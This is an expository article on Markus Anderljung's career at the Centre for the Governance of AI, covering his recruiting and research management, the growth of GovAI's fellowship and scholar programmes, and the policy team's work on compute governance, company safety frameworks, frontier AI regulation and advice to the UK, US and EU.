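# Markus Anderljung's role in building GovAI's policy research team and fellowship programs

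## Recruiting and managing researchers at GovAI from 2018

Markus Anderljung is an AI policy researcher who has worked since 2018 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training non-profit with offices in London and Washington, DC. GovAI publishes research on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It also advises governments and AI companies, and brings new people into the field, mainly through a three-month fellowship. Anderljung joined as a project manager; he did not found GovAI and has never been its director. Much of his work since then has been recruiting and managing researchers and, later, leading their research.

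### Origins and leadership

GovAI has given two founding dates. It now traces itself to Yale University in 2016, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe as founding director. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the 2021 announcement that the group was leaving Oxford, gives 2018 in the main text. A footnote explains that the Centre succeeded a Yale group on the global politics of AI, which began in 2016, and an Oxford programme, which began in 2017. Anderljung therefore joined in the year the Centre got its name, after two years of research and hiring. GovAI (2018) presented the name as a way of signalling past and future growth. The Centre then had five full-time researchers and belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that closed in 2024.

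Dafoe ran GovAI until 2021, when he had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI could remain a university centre only with a dual appointment. Leaving Oxford also made sense because a non-profit would have less administrative overhead and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

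According to the announcement, Dafoe would stay on as co-leader. It was posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. A reader there objected that a DeepMind employee would help steer research on how governments should regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would step out of the decision concerned, and that it wanted a board on which none of industry, policy or academia had a majority. By the relaunch in October 2021, Dafoe's title was President, and GovAI described his role as advising and collaborating on research. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, led the organisation as Acting Director and is now its Executive Director.

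In GovAI's review of 2021, Garfinkel credited the work of moving out of Oxford "particularly" to Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, then the heads of policy, strategy and operations. Over several months the team completed the move, restructured management, built a website, raised $3.8 million and found a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides a project with legal and administrative infrastructure. The first sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism. The last was Effective Ventures, from which GovAI separated in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). GovAI now consists of a US charity and a British subsidiary, and Anderljung is one of three people on the subsidiary's board.

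### Anderljung's posts

Anderljung studied history and philosophy of science, graduated in 2016, and returned to Sweden to work as a management consultant at EY in Stockholm. He then ran Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year. In *Fireside Chat* (Anderljung and Garfinkel), he says he thought his advantage was being "a management consultant who understands the research", so he applied to several organisations, including GovAI, that might need someone with skills in operations and recruitment. He saw AI governance as one of a class of areas that seemed useful, and had not concluded that it mattered more than anything else.

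In 2018 he and Jade Leung became GovAI's project managers, filling one and a half full-time posts between them. Leung had left by the end of 2020, and Carlier joined as a project manager after her. Anderljung still described himself as project manager in September 2020. By October 2021 he was Head of Policy and a Research Fellow. He was also Deputy Director at some point. His biography in the 2024 annual report mentions that post without a date and places it before his secondment (a temporary loan) to the UK Cabinet Office. He most likely held it between September 2020 and October 2021, though this is a guess.

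As Head of Policy, he announced a dedicated policy team in August 2022. In 2024 GovAI split that team into more flexible workstreams, research groups each organised around one subject, and made him Director of Policy and Research, which extended his remit from one team to all of GovAI's research. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, written in early 2026, lists him under that title. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* profile page also did in April 2026, but the page may have been out of date, because it described him as "currently" drafting a European code of practice, which the annual report treats as a past job.

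By November 2026, Anderljung no longer held that title. GovAI's *Team* page lists him as Principal Researcher and John Halstead as Director of Research. Halstead had joined GovAI as a Research Scholar, a one-year visiting post, and then led its work on threat modelling, the study of how AI could contribute to particular kinds of harm. GovAI seems not to have announced the change publicly and gives no reason for it. It is unclear from the titles alone whether Anderljung stepped back from management by choice, or how much of his old job Halstead took over.

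### The project manager's job

Anderljung gave the fullest description of his work in his first years himself, in *AMA* (Anderljung, 2020), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2020 GovAI was hiring another project manager to work alongside him, and he divided his workload into seven parts to show applicants what they might take over.

Operations came first and included budgets, fundraising, grant reports, contracts, visas, the website and a new office, though FHI's central staff did much of this work. Team management meant regular check-ins with everyone, plus meetings and events. Outreach was mostly talks and a webinar series. Under strategy, Anderljung listed working with Dafoe and the others on what GovAI should spend its time on. This was a fair description of his position, since he had a say in GovAI's direction but Dafoe was the director.

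Besides running hiring rounds, Anderljung helped new people settle in and supervised some of the fellows. He also looked for researchers GovAI might want in future and built relationships with them by inviting them to visit and give talks. The annual reports support part of his account, since both GovAI (2019) and GovAI (2020) give his email address as the contact for anyone interested in joining.

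Research management ranged from checking whether a project was on schedule to criticizing drafts in detail, deciding where and in what form to publish, and occasionally co-authoring. Policy engagement was the least developed of the seven. GovAI mostly looked for valuable opportunities and took them as they arose, but Anderljung wanted it to define policy goals and then work out how to make them more likely. He expected a newcomer to start with operations, recruitment and events and grow into research management and policy, because those two required substantial background in the field. He also disliked the use of "operations" to mean everything except research, though he admitted doing this himself. He thought it lumped together very different skills and probably led people to undervalue them.

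When someone asked what makes a good research manager, Anderljung put understanding the research first. Ideally, the manager could contribute to the work at least a little and would have thought-out views on why it matters and what it connects to. Next he wanted common sense and broad interests, which help a manager spot related work and foresee how a project might go wrong. He also wanted intellectual habits such as humility and calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants), since a manager may be the main person passing these on to newcomers. He considered it very important to have people skills, such as knowing what motivates a researcher, what blocks them, and how to handle a collaboration that goes badly. He thought the job suited someone who enjoys dabbling in many questions more than studying one in depth, and who is content to stay in the background and "let the researchers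 shine".

Anderljung gave researchers practical advice. Fellows joining GovAI often wrote out at least five research ideas and scored each for fit, importance, excitement and tractability, so that they did not settle on their first idea. He told people to decide early what kind of document they were writing, because converting a piece from one style to another could take up to 20 hours. He advised beginners to help with a senior researcher's existing agenda, where they would be clearly useful, before trying to interest that person in their own ideas. When researchers wanted feedback from busy people, he suggested sending each person only the two or three questions on which they were expert.

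The post was meant to attract applicants and describes how Anderljung thought the work should go. It is good evidence of his duties and approach, but weaker evidence of how well he managed people.

### Whom he wanted to hire

Anderljung thought GovAI lacked expertise in institutional design, such as how to set up the next body like Facebook's Oversight Board, the outside panel that rules on the company's content decisions. Another gap was in turning research into policy proposals, such as what European AI policy GovAI should support or how a system for monitoring computing power might work. He also wanted expertise in AI forecasting and the relevant parts of history and economics. More generally, he thought the field neglected useful work that people found dull, such as careful historical case studies and long-run data series, because many of those drawn to it had mathematical or philosophical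 minds and liked conceptually hard problems.

Anderljung thought that effective altruists undervalue specialisation. He first said only that most of a person's impact in a role comes after the first year. When a questioner pointed out that hardly anyone would disagree, he conceded this and said his real view was stronger. He argued that skill in a role grows for several years, and that although this growth slows, the growth in impact need not. One outstanding paper on a topic is much more valuable than five mediocre ones on different topics, so the last gains in skill may count most. One worry, strongest early in a career, is getting stuck with expertise that few employers want. He answered that much of the benefit may come from staying in one field or organisation while taking on more responsibility, which is roughly what he went on to do.

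The same reasoning led him towards experienced professionals, who need less training and can be judged on their past work. Anderljung accepted that established people rarely change direction, while students do so easily, but he thought nobody had tried very hard to recruit them. Someone with ten years' experience might also feel out of place in a group mostly in their twenties. He proposed offering senior researchers in neighbouring subjects an interesting agenda, strong collaborators and perhaps money, and holding specialist conferences where they could see how their own work fitted in.

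GovAI was already doing something similar to the method Anderljung described, in which researchers visit first and take posts later. The political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager and the economist Anton Korinek were among its visitors in 2019. Barnhart and Trager became visiting senior fellows in 2020, and by the relaunch in October 2021 all three were leading parts of GovAI's research. Trager was still on the team page in November 2026. GovAI does not say who recruited each of them, but Dafoe had written papers with both Barnhart and Trager, so the credit may well be his.

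### A hand in the research agenda

Dafoe wrote GovAI's 2018 research agenda and the 2020 essay explaining how its work was supposed to do good. Anderljung influenced the research more through individual projects. When he listed those he had been "especially involved" with, he named other people as leaders: Baobao Zhang for surveys of the public and of machine-learning researchers, Aaron Tucker for a study of what follows if AI systems learn from less data, and Stefan Torges for a submission on the European Union's plans for AI. Carolyn Ashurst and Carina Prunkl led the work on NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference that in 2020 began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. Anderljung co-authored several of the resulting papers, usually as second or third author.

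The June 2021 list *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* shows the same division of labour. Anderljung and Carlier (2021) collected about eighteen proposals from people at GovAI, on subjects from Chinese nuclear safety to the role of cloud-computing providers, and named the author of each. Korinek wrote on inequality, and Garfinkel on what earlier fears about nanotechnology might teach people worried about AI. In one of his own entries, Anderljung asked whether technology investment has bubbles like those in financial markets. In another, he asked whether strict Californian rules on AI would spread to other places because companies find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere, and he added that two other people probably knew more about this than he did.

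The list was for junior researchers unsure what to work on. In the post introducing it, Anderljung and Carlier did not strongly claim that these were the most important questions, and said each entry reflected only its writer's views. The list was therefore more a way to recruit and match researchers than a research agenda. Readers who wanted to pursue an idea could write in to find a mentor or collaborators, and those working alone could check that nobody else had started on it.

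In the 2020 session, Anderljung said he would be keen for someone to study whether European AI rules would spread worldwide, a phenomenon known as the Brussels Effect. By June 2021 he was working on the question himself with Charlotte Siegmann and others, and the finished report is among the publications on his profile.

### Early aims and later size

In the conversation with Garfinkel, while still project manager, Anderljung said he hoped to see a team of a dozen great researchers in Oxford "a few years down the line". He also hoped that GovAI and its peers would by then have at least fairly solid answers when a company asked what its publication norms should be (which research results to release and which to hold back), or which internal mechanisms would hold it accountable to its own principles. "I don't think we have that yet," he said.

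GovAI's headcount has far outgrown the first aim. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting visiting posts. Spending rose from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025.

But Anderljung had been talking about researchers, whose number grew more slowly. GovAI counted nine core researchers in 2020. It put its research team at 11 at the start of 2025 and 17 at the end. If those counts are comparable, which is uncertain, the team grew by two in four years and then by six in one. Much of the other hiring was in operations, where GovAI had to replace services Effective Ventures used to provide. Spending doubled without a doubling of research, partly because rent, equipment and fitting out a London office took about a fifth of the 2025 budget, up from a tenth of a much smaller budget the year before. The team moved from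 Oxford to London in April 2025, before it passed a dozen researchers.

Anderljung shared responsibility for the growth with several colleagues. Garfinkel set the direction, chief of staff Georg Arndt managed the non-research staff, and Valerie Belu ran the training programmes. Anderljung was in charge of research during the 2025 expansion.

It is harder to judge whether the hope of having good advice for companies has been met. On accountability, GovAI researchers wrote in 2024 and 2025 about internal audit at AI companies, proposed a way to grade the companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on which risks they will not accept), and studied how outsiders could check whether a company keeps to its framework. GovAI also gave some companies comments on their drafts. It still calls designing such frameworks well "a considerable challenge". GovAI did not list publication norms,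 the first example Anderljung gave, among the main research areas it reported for either year.

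## The fellowships: design, selection and growth

### A way into the field

Garfinkel got into AI governance in 2016 through good timing. He had studied physics and philosophy and was growing interested in effective altruism when Dafoe was looking for researchers. When Garfinkel and Anderljung compared their careers, Anderljung remarked that this "sounds a bit random," and Garfinkel half agreed. Anderljung complained that the field had still not built institutions "that provide clear pathways for people".

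Anderljung offered GovAI's fellowship, which began in 2019, as one example of how to bring junior people into the field. GovAI awarded ten places a year. He estimated that there were fewer than a dozen comparable junior openings a year at other organizations, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. If he was right, the fellowship nearly doubled the number of openings.

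In 2018 GovAI was already hearing from many people around the world who wanted to join. In GovAI's review of 2021, Garfinkel wrote that many people had retrained, moved across the world or left better-paid careers to enter the field. A funded three-month fellowship is a cheaper way to find out whether the work suits someone. Anderljung advertised the fellowship in 2020 as a chance to get up to speed and test one's fit for AI governance research.

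### From application to finished project

For the summer 2026 round, applicants submitted written applications by 4 January and then took an automated assessment. Those who passed did a paid work test from home in January and a remote interview in February, and GovAI made its final decisions in March. It looked for relevant expertise, good judgement and fit with the team, as well as the quality of the work.

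GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, so it is understandable that the first stage is automated. But an automated filter may reject people with unusual backgrounds, including some who would suit a programme for newcomers.

Places were already scarce when the programme was small. In the 2020 question-and-answer session, a reader told Anderljung that they were studying the Brussels Effect on their own because they assumed nobody else would. Anderljung suggested applying for the fellowship, warned that GovAI got many more good applications than it could accept, and offered to look at the work himself if the application failed.

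GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor, and fellows spend the first week or two settling on a topic. In the early years, fellows often began by listing at least five research ideas and scoring them on four criteria. Two of these, fit and excitement, are about the researcher as much as the subject, which makes sense in a programme meant partly to show people whether they should be doing this work.

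Fellows spend most of the rest of the three months on their projects. Anderljung advised researchers to write outlines early and often, and to start drafting before they felt comfortable, because an argument usually seems clearer in the head than it is. For those who struggled to start, he suggested dictating, or setting a timer and writing without editing until it went off. He thought a researcher's manager should set deadlines, organise talks and introduce them to the right people. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022), some fellows tried subjects entirely new to them, while others extended existing research.

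Alongside the project, fellows attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, meant to give them a broad view of the field. They also get career advice and some chances to do hands-on policy work. In its call for summer 2023, GovAI offered a stipend for travel, accommodation and living costs, and said it could sponsor visas. At the time, fellows worked in Oxford, but since 2025 they have worked in GovAI's London office or in Washington.

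### Cohorts and applications

GovAI reported in 2019 that the first round, held that year, drew over 250 applications and led to a summer cohort of five. It planned a spring and a summer cohort for 2020. In September 2020, Anderljung expected applications for the next round to open within about a month, but by the end of the year GovAI expected to open them in spring 2021. At least one early cohort had only four people.

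The fellowships later grew from 12 fellows in 2022 to 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024 and planned for more than 60 in 2025.

It beat that target, though its annual report for 2025 gives two different totals. Garfinkel wrote in his opening note that a record 74 people took part in the fellowship, but the chapter on training gives the number as 81. GovAI does not explain the difference, which might come from withdrawals or from counting at a different date. The higher number is probably the one to use, because only 81 fits GovAI's stated growth of 125% over 2024 and the rise of nearly 25% it expected from hosting around 100 fellows in 2026.

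Applications grew far faster than places. The table gives GovAI's counts and two rough ways of turning them into a success rate.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of the year's applications | Next year's fellows as a share of the same applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% | 0.6% (if GovAI hosts 100) |

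The last column is there because applications and fellows from the same calendar year may belong to different cohorts. The deadline for a summer place has fallen in early or mid-January, so many people probably apply in the year before they would start. GovAI does not say which cohorts its yearly totals cover. Whichever way the years are matched, the chance of a place fell steeply between the 2023 and 2024 applications and has stayed below 1%. If the true number of fellows in 2025 was 74, the rate for that year is 0.4%.

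In the annual report for 2024, Garfinkel wrote that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years. That is hard to reconcile with the record of the first round. A hundredfold rise to 9,700 would mean fewer than 100 applications in 2021, well under half the number GovAI received in 2019. Measured from 2019, the increase is still very large, but at most 39-fold.

GovAI took the jump in 2024 as a sign of rising interest in the field, and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Interest surely grew, but a 14-fold rise in one year may also be partly due to wider advertising or to applications becoming easier to write. The applicants' strength is also hard to judge from the totals. A rate of 0.4% could mean that GovAI turns away hundreds of excellent people, or that thousands now apply with little expectation of getting in.

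### Supervisors, Washington and the Applied Track

Supervision was an obvious limit on growth. GovAI ended 2025 with 17 researchers, while that year's three cohorts averaged 27 fellows. If the researchers had supervised every fellow, each would have had about two per cohort on top of their own research. In its report on 2023, GovAI expected larger cohorts to need more outside supervisors. By the end of 2024 it had found many more, which it credited partly to the fellows' skills and good work. Outside supervisors let the programme grow faster than the staff did, but GovAI has less control over what they do. For 2025 it planned new procedures for choosing supervisors and managing fellows.

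The second big change was a Washington, DC cohort for people who want careers in American AI policy, which started in October 2025. For 2026, GovAI planned to enlarge the cohort and move it to the summer, so that it would run alongside London's. AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, an entry on a listings site, lists dates of 8 June to 28 August, a stipend of $21,000 and a requirement that applicants have permission to work in the United States. The London program can sponsor a temporary visa, so the Washington cohort draws on a narrower pool of applicants.

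GovAI also widened the range of people it invited. *Summer Fellowship 2024* sought people who were early in their careers or new to AI governance. *Summer Fellowship 2025* explicitly added established professionals new to the field, and *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* welcomed experienced researchers and policy professionals from neighbouring fields. Anderljung had argued in 2020 for recruiting such people. GovAI planned to go further with a Senior Visiting Fellowship in 2025, but did not list one among the programmes it reported running that year.

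The 2026 call was for a "Research Track" because GovAI had added a second track in London. GovAI saw growing demand for people in non-research roles and set up the Applied Track as a trial for summer 2026. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and program managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand. Fellows on this track attend the same kind of seminars and expert sessions as those on the Research Track, but their projects are in work other than research. GovAI looked for people who had already run events, raised money, managed programs or done similar work in other fields. The track was also open to researchers hoping to change direction.

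The Applied Track departs considerably from the original design. The fellowship began as a way to test whether someone could do AI governance research. A fundraiser with ten years' experience doesn't need to be tested in fundraising, but GovAI can offer that person knowledge of the subject and contacts. The track also lumps together many of the skills that Anderljung had disliked seeing grouped as "operations", though at least it does so to bring in more people who have them.

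### A course for people with jobs and a post for a year

The Policy Program is GovAI's part-time alternative for people whose jobs rule out three months of full-time work. The first version, in early 2023, lasted eight weeks and was for people working in US policy or hoping to. Participants studied assigned material on AI, its risks and policy tools for dealing with them, and attended workshops and seminars.

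GovAI expected to pilot at least one new programme in 2024, most likely based on this one, but did not run the second round until 2025. By then the course was twelve weeks long and fully remote. Sixteen people completed it, and 90% of survey respondents said they would strongly recommend it. In a group this small, one or two answers can change that percentage considerably, and participants could recommend the course even if it had not changed their work. GovAI planned two more rounds for 2026, the later one for congressional and executive-branch staff and think-tank researchers.

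The Research Scholar posts, by contrast, last a year, during which their holders count as GovAI staff. The posts are meant to give people time to build expertise and contacts while doing useful work. Some scholars also go on secondment to a government department or international body.

The scholars GovAI listed in May 2024 had varied backgrounds. Claire Dennis, a former US diplomat, was studying how countries might share the benefits of AI. Peter Wills, who had clerked at the Supreme Court of Canada, worked on who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. Ben Clifford had been project manager for an international scientific report on AI safety that involved thirty countries.

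Research by Amelia Michael, who became a scholar in 2025, is a good example of what a scholar can do in a year. American technology companies were interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Michael asked whether it was cheaper there than in the United States. She estimated the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre in each country and found that the totals were similar. Construction cost more in the United States and permits took longer, but energy was cheaper. Michael concluded that something else, such as subsidies or business opportunities, might explain the companies' interest. She called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates and public data were sparse.

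Unlike the fellowship, the scholar programme has stayed small. GovAI hosted 13 scholars between the start of 2023 and spring 2024, supported 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. Cost is a likely reason, since each scholar needs a place on the team for a whole year. In 2024, GovAI also decided to try giving scholars more guidance and involving them more closely in existing research projects, which limits how many it can usefully take.

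The two programmes can work as successive steps. Lennart Heim came to GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff as a researcher. He worked on compute governance, the use of computing hardware to govern AI.

### Who ran the programmes

It is unclear who first proposed the fellowship. When it began in 2019, Dafoe was director and Anderljung and Leung were project managers. Anderljung's part in the early years is better documented. He handled recruitment and supervised a few of the fellows, but did not claim to have designed the programme alone.

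The record is thinnest for 2021. In its review of that year, GovAI said it would probably open a research management post, but did not say who ran the fellowship. Anderljung may well have kept some responsibility for it until the move out of Oxford.

After that, Emma Bluemke deserves most of the credit. She led research management for about two years and left around the start of 2024, so she must have started in about early 2022. GovAI says she turned a four-person cohort "with very little structure" into a large, organised programme and developed the regular expert sessions, career advice and opportunities for policy work. Much of today's fellowship, apart from the research project, therefore dates from her time.

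Valerie Belu took over the fellowships in early 2024. She had a doctorate in politics from Oxford, where she had also taught, and had held a fellowship at the London School of Economics. GovAI was then considering creating the post of Head of Talent Development, but said it would fill it only if it found an exceptional candidate. It gave Belu the job in January 2025 and made her Director of Talent that June. Her team grew to four people that year, including Martin Fukui, who coordinated the Washington fellowship. While she ran the fellowships, the number of fellows rose from 36 to 81, and GovAI hosted its first Washington cohort and revived the Policy Program.

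By then Anderljung was probably most closely linked to these programmes through the Research Scholars, who worked on the research topics he oversaw as Director of Policy and Research. GovAI planned to take on more scholars as its research and policy teams grew. But much of the scholars' support came from Stephen Clare rather than Anderljung. Clare joined as a research manager in 2024, and the scholar cohorts were one of his main responsibilities.

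## Setting up the policy team and advising governments

In 2020 Anderljung wanted GovAI to set itself policy goals, and two years later he had a team for this. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022), he wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. GovAI's own research had the same gap. A year earlier, GovAI had described most of its work as "fairly foundational", with concrete advice for policymakers only starting to appear.

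### The plan

Anderljung wanted the team to focus on developing policy, which meant working out recommendations and checking whether they were good. It would also do some advising and advocacy, but he expected "to lean heavily on other actors for that". He did not explain the choice, though it made sense for a team of three that hoped to help the American, British and EU governments as well as AI companies. But GovAI would often depend on others to get its proposals adopted.

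Anderljung led the team from the San Francisco Bay Area, while most of GovAI was in Oxford. The other members were Lennart Heim and Jonas Schuett, a lawyer who now goes by Jonas Freund. They planned to pursue a handful of "bets" at a time and began with compute governance, corporate governance, and AI regulation. Heim specialised in compute governance, and the team asked whether computing hardware is an especially useful point of control. It might let governments monitor what AI systems can do, restrict access to them, or single out the riskiest for close scrutiny. Schuett specialised in corporate governance: what AI companies could learn from risk management in other industries, how a board can best oversee managers, and how to design an ethics board. On AI regulation, the team asked whether the law should target foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), what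 it should require of AI systems, and how regulators could become more expert and adaptable.

GovAI listed six ways of working:

- start from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and reason back to what someone should do now;
- prepare for a particular event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme;
- propose an intermediate goal and test whether it is a good one;
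- take one policy tool, such as control over hardware, and ask what it can and should do;
- evaluate other people's proposals, such as admitting more skilled immigrants to the US and UK;
- advise decision-makers on something they are already designing, such as the National AI Research Resource, a planned American facility to give researchers computing power and data.

GovAI's later work reflects some of these more clearly than others. Anderljung's example of an intermediate goal was to have outside experts scrutinise the most powerful models without spreading the models' capabilities. He was first author of a 2023 paper on this, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. By around the start of 2024, when GovAI published the job advertisement *Policy Team Project Manager*, the team had added external scrutiny to its three original subjects. GovAI's publication lists from 2023 onwards include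 nothing on skilled immigration or an Apollo-scale investment.

### Computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, covers Heim's subject most fully. In their summary for GovAI's website, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe the paper as the work of nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry. Girish Sastry was the first author, Heim the second and Anderljung the fourth, so the Policy Team deserves only part of the credit.

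The nineteen researchers thought hardware was a particularly good point of intervention. Unlike data and algorithms, it is something governments can detect, count and keep people from using, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. They also warned that some possible policies were much closer to being usable than others, and that badly designed ones could damage privacy or the economy, or concentrate power.

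Heim, Anderljung and Haydn Belfield made the case more briefly in *Lawfare*, an online magazine on law and national security. In May 2024 GovAI and Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, held a roundtable on it. Heim also wrote with Janet Egan about know-your-customer rules, which would make companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities, as banks do. GovAI noted that the US government was exploring such measures, and linked to a federal notice from January 2021. That was more than two years before Heim and Egan's paper, so the government's interest did not start with them.

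### Company safety frameworks

Schuett's papers followed the questions in the announcement closely. He argued that AI companies need internal auditors who can tell the board what risks the company is taking. With Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier he wrote about how to design an ethics board, and with Leonie Koessler he reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries. He also led a 2023 survey, with Anderljung as one of six co-authors, in which experts from companies, universities and civil society gave their views on 50 statements about what AI companies should do. They largely agreed on a range of measures.

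This research became more immediately useful in 2024, when leading companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A company writing a framework has to decide how much risk is too much and how to show that a model stays below that level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote about where to set such thresholds, and Jide Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung designed a rubric for grading frameworks. Marie Davidsen Buhl led a paper with Schuett, Anderljung and others on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Schuett then worked with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on a template for a safety case arguing that a model is not good enough at hacking to significantly raise the risk of cyberattacks.

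In November 2024 GovAI and the institute held a conference on the Seoul commitments. About 100 people came from universities, civil society and the companies that had signed, and speakers presented 51 papers. The signatories had to write the frameworks, so the research reached the right audience. GovAI reported several areas of consensus but did not name them in its annual report, so it is hard to tell whether any company changed its plans.

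Some of the later work is more critical of company practice. In 2025 Sophie Williams, Schuett, Anderljung and two colleagues examined policies that allow a company to weaken its safeguards because of what a competitor has released. Among the concerns they raised was that if every company had such a policy, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

### Regulation

Anderljung took the lead on regulation. He was first author, with 23 co-authors, of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three difficulties in regulating these models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and it is hard to stop the abilities from spreading. The paper describes industry self-regulation as an important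 first step but argues that governments would have to create standards and make companies comply. It proposes a first set of safety standards, and its options for government include giving a supervisory authority powers of enforcement and requiring a licence for frontier models. For the most capable models, this largely answered the team's 2022 question about whether to regulate foundation models.

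GovAI called the paper one of the earliest and most thorough treatments of the case for regulating frontier AI, and said it also covered the downsides. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, and a witness before the House of Representatives also cited it. The interim international scientific report on AI safety cited it too. The paper clearly reached lawmakers, but a citation by a witness is weak evidence that it persuaded them.

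In 2024 Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues examined how specific the requirements should be. A regulator can set a broad principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, or a precise rule, such as that companies must test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Schuett and his colleagues recommended choosing a point between the two for each requirement and moving it over time. Jamie Bernardi led another 2024 paper, co-written by Anderljung, on a limit of the whole approach. As more developers become able to build advanced AI, controlling what they build becomes less feasible. Bernardi and his co-authors therefore wanted society to get better at avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

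The 2025 report *From Turing to Tomorrow* applied some of this thinking to Britain. Oliver Ritchie, who had advised ministers at the Treasury, wrote it with Anderljung and Tom Rachman. They traced the history of British AI policy and proposed a flexible, mainly principles-based regulator for the development of advanced AI.

### Advising the British government

Anderljung and Schuett advised the British government before the Policy Team existed. In spring 2022 they spent a few months on loan to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, part of the Cabinet Office, working on how the UK should regulate AI. Schuett may not yet have been on GovAI's staff, since, according to his biography, he did his government work before joining.

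Four days after the announcement, with the team in place, Heim and Anderljung (2022) submitted *Future of Compute Review* in response to a British call for evidence on computing. Britain was then leaving AI to its existing regulators in fields such as finance, communications and competition. Anderljung admitted that GovAI would struggle to build expertise in all these fields, but hoped to add more over time and make contacts who could help with the rest.

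Demand for policy advice rose in 2023, when the UK held the first global AI Safety Summit and founded the body that became the AI Security Institute. GovAI wrote memos for officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Garfinkel and Heim published advice on what the summit should aim to achieve. By 2024, some of GovAI's staff had been seconded to both the department and the institute, and two more people were on loan to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Through these secondments, GovAI's researchers bring expertise to understaffed offices and learn how officials make decisions. But secondees work for their hosts, so GovAI can take little credit for the resulting policies.

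In October 2024 GovAI held a workshop with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on the government's forthcoming proposals for a frontier AI law. In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, spoke at a GovAI event on the two years since the summit.

### Advising the American government

GovAI has given much of its advice to the US government in writing. Federal agencies often ask for public comments while drafting a policy. In 2022 GovAI responded to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was writing a framework for managing AI risk, and commented on the interim report for the National AI Research Resource. In its comments on the report, GovAI predicted that companies would become more reluctant to let others download their large models, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse. In 2023 Schuett,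 Anderljung, Heim and Elizabeth Seger wrote GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, addressed to the White House science office. Garfinkel and Anderljung also met policymakers in Washington that year.

All five pieces of policy advice in GovAI's report for 2024 concern American policy, and Anderljung co-wrote four of them. Their subjects include the risks of misuse and what developers of advanced models should have to report to the government. GovAI presents such advice as the views of the individual researchers rather than its own.

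In its report on 2023, GovAI said it planned to expand its work with American policymakers and hire one or two researchers in Washington. A year later, it said it had spent "comparatively less time" with policymakers in the US during 2024. It did not explain why, but having no office there probably made it harder to build relationships with policymakers, which are more useful than written comments.

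In 2025 GovAI took on two Research Scholars for US policy and started its Washington fellowship. Its researchers advised on exporting American AI and on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. By the summer of 2026, when GovAI advertised for a Head of US Policy to lead this work, the US policy team had six researchers and GovAI hoped it might grow to dozens. GovAI called the lack of a dedicated leader its largest constraint in Washington. Applications were due by 6 August, but in November GovAI's team page listed nobody with that title.

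The new head will report to Garfinkel rather than to whoever directs research. GovAI also wants its staff to act as "honest brokers" who help policymakers make informed decisions, and it wants a leader who does not advocate for predetermined conclusions. In 2022, Anderljung left room for some advocacy. The stricter position may help in Washington, where GovAI wants to work with people who have very different priorities.

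### The European code of practice

Anderljung's most official role was as one of the vice-chairs who drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code sets out how companies that provide these models can meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. He worked on the part covering models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks on a large scale. Participants discussed the drafts in four working groups, each with its own chairs and vice-chairs.

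Anderljung held the post as an individual, not as a representative of GovAI, and the code is not a GovAI document. According to the European Commission, its AI Office selected and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, who were independent experts. GovAI nevertheless reports his role under its own policy engagement for both 2024 and 2025. This is partly justified, since he led GovAI's research at the time and the subject was close to his team's work on safety frameworks.

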